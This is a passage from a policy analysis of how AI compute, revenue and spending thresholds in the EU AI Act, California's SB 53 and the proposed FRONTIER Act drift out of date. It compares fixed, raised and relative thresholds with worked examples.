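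In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, which could have helped the Commission rely less on compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the number, although tens of models were likely to cross it within months.

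The Commission has a practical reason to want fewer models above the threshold. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is right, that is about one person for every two models. A higher threshold would reduce each person's workload, but so would hiring more staff or doing lighter checks on models that tests have shown to be harmless.

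### California's yearly recommendations

The California Department of Technology can suggest raising or lowering a threshold, or replacing the metric, in its yearly recommendations, but only the legislature can make the change. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

California nearly chose a faster procedure. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. Amendments replaced that power with the department's annual report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

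Leaving the change to the legislature lets elected members decide who has legal duties, but it is slow. An ordinary bill that passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, a year after the recommendation behind it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a new threshold based on that recommendation would be three times too high when it took effect. The legislature may also do nothing, and Reason Foundation doubts that the department will persuade it to act.

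The department's remit is broad, but it must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and a federal official later raised the threshold, the department would have to recommend the same increase or explain why doing so would defeat those purposes.

A separate proposal could make the number less important. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 18, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the legislature took that literally, every AI company would have some duties, however little compute it used.

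### A power that works in one direction

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. At least every two years, the official must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Trahan released an updated bill in November that adds a category of catastrophic risk from self-improving AI.

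The limit protects small developers. A startup that stays below the threshold knows that officials cannot extend the law to it without a new act of Congress. The limit also restrains an agency that might want to enlarge its own role.

However, the limit conflicts with the bill's instructions. The official must set each threshold where it best separates dangerous developers from harmless ones, taking into account inflation, the cost of training and advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because it brings smaller companies over it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. If the official concluded that 2 × 10^25 operations was now the right figure, they would legally have to leave the threshold at 10^26.

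A mistaken increase could also be hard to reverse. Suppose the official raises the threshold to 10^27 and a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations then turns out to be dangerous. Repealing the regulation might restore the original 10^26, but a developer could argue that a repeal is a decrease, which the bill doesn't authorize.

### Three thresholds after two years

Kumar and Manning also examined thresholds set relative to the largest training run so far. A regulator might, for example, cover every new model within a factor of ten of that run and update the threshold every three months. They forecast that such a rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at roughly 6 to 35 models, but a regulator could still plan its staffing around a fairly stable number.

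An example shows how the choices differ. Suppose the largest run today takes 10^27 FLOP, which is about the figure Sacks gave for leading models. Epoch's median scenario has the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. Suppose also that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the conservative rate used earlier. After two years:

Largest run: 10^27 × 4.6^2 ≈ 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP

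Compute needed to match today's leading model: 10^27 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose three thresholds all start at 10^26. The first is fixed and stays there. An official raises the second to 10^27. The third is always a tenth of the largest training run, and it rises to 2.1 × 10^27.

| Model released in two years | Training compute (FLOP) | Fixed | Raised | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New leading model | 2.1 × 10^28 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
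| Model from a smaller rival | 1.5 × 10^27 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Equal to today's leading model | 1.1 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Equal to a 10^26 model of today | 1.1 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the fixed threshold covers a model as capable as today's best, and it barely does. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, which is Epoch's best guess, that model would take 10^25 FLOP and none of the three thresholds would cover it. Under the raised threshold, a developer could train a model with just under 10^27 FLOP two years from now and have no duties, even though the model would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^27 FLOP today, far beyond the current leaders.

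To keep covering what a 10^26 model can do today, the threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25. That would mean more work for the regulator, because Kumar and Manning's medians imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, compared with 34 above 10^26 and 17 above 10^27.

One argument for raising the threshold is that in two years regulators will know today's models well and may have found them safe enough to leave alone. This is reasonable for a capability that has caused no trouble, but much less so for hacking, since in August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out critical cyber capability in one of its models. Kumar and Manning leave the question open, noting that the case for a relative threshold depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. For catastrophic risk, the absolute level seems the better guide, as it does for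 capability scores.

### What developers can know in advance

A relative threshold is also the hardest for a developer to predict, because it depends on other companies' training runs. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, which is 10^27 FLOP, and seven companies are each planning models of about 3 × 10^26. If another company then releases a model that took 10^28, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^27 and all seven planned models fall below it. The seven companies couldn't have known this when they began, and the new threshold would be only as reliable as the estimate of one rival's compute.

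Epoch AI uses a different relative definition in its database, counting a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. That suits researchers looking back at the data, but a developer bound by such a rule would have to know its rivals' compute to tell whether its own model was in the top five.

A fixed threshold is the easiest to plan around, but developers can also plan around a changing one if they get enough notice. The FRONTIER Act applies its 180-day delay to increases, where developers rarely need time to prepare. An increase only removes duties, so the delay mostly keeps developers under rules the official has already decided to lift. Notice is much more useful before a decrease, which could otherwise impose new duties on a company halfway through a training run.

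A 180-day notice period would make the threshold only slightly less accurate. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls by a factor of about 1.7 in 180 days and by a factor of nine in the two years that may pass between the bill's reviews. A legislature that wants both accuracy and predictability would therefore do better to shorten the time between reviews than to shorten the notice period.

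Faster procedures help only if officials use them. More than a year after the Biden order, the Secretary of Commerce had not replaced its interim threshold of 10^26 operations. The European Commission has also had the power to act alone, and by mid-2025 governments were pressing it to do so. The FRONTIER Act includes a duty to publish a reasoned decision by a fixed date, which at least makes inaction visible.

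### Whether dollar thresholds drift too

A revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly if its purpose is to identify companies that can afford to comply. At 3 percent inflation, California's $500 million threshold would be worth about $471 million in today's money after two years. More companies will cross it because the industry is growing. Epoch found revenue growing at a pace similar to investment, about threefold a year, and at that rate a company with $60 million in sales today would have $540 million in two years. That company would be better able to pay for compliance, so the threshold would be working as intended. A power that can only raise the number suits this purpose fairly well, because prices rarely fall for long.

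The drift is faster if the threshold counts AI revenue alone, as Anthropic's formula does, because AI is spreading through ordinary software.

Spending thresholds are more like compute thresholds. If a developer's spending triples each year, from $80 million to $240 million and then $720 million, its three-year total passes the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold even if it remains far behind the leaders. That is a reason to raise the threshold. But a laboratory that copies known methods can reach a given capability more cheaply every year, so a threshold meant to catch dangerous developers should come down. Under the July bill, the official could raise the threshold for the first reason but not lower it for the second.
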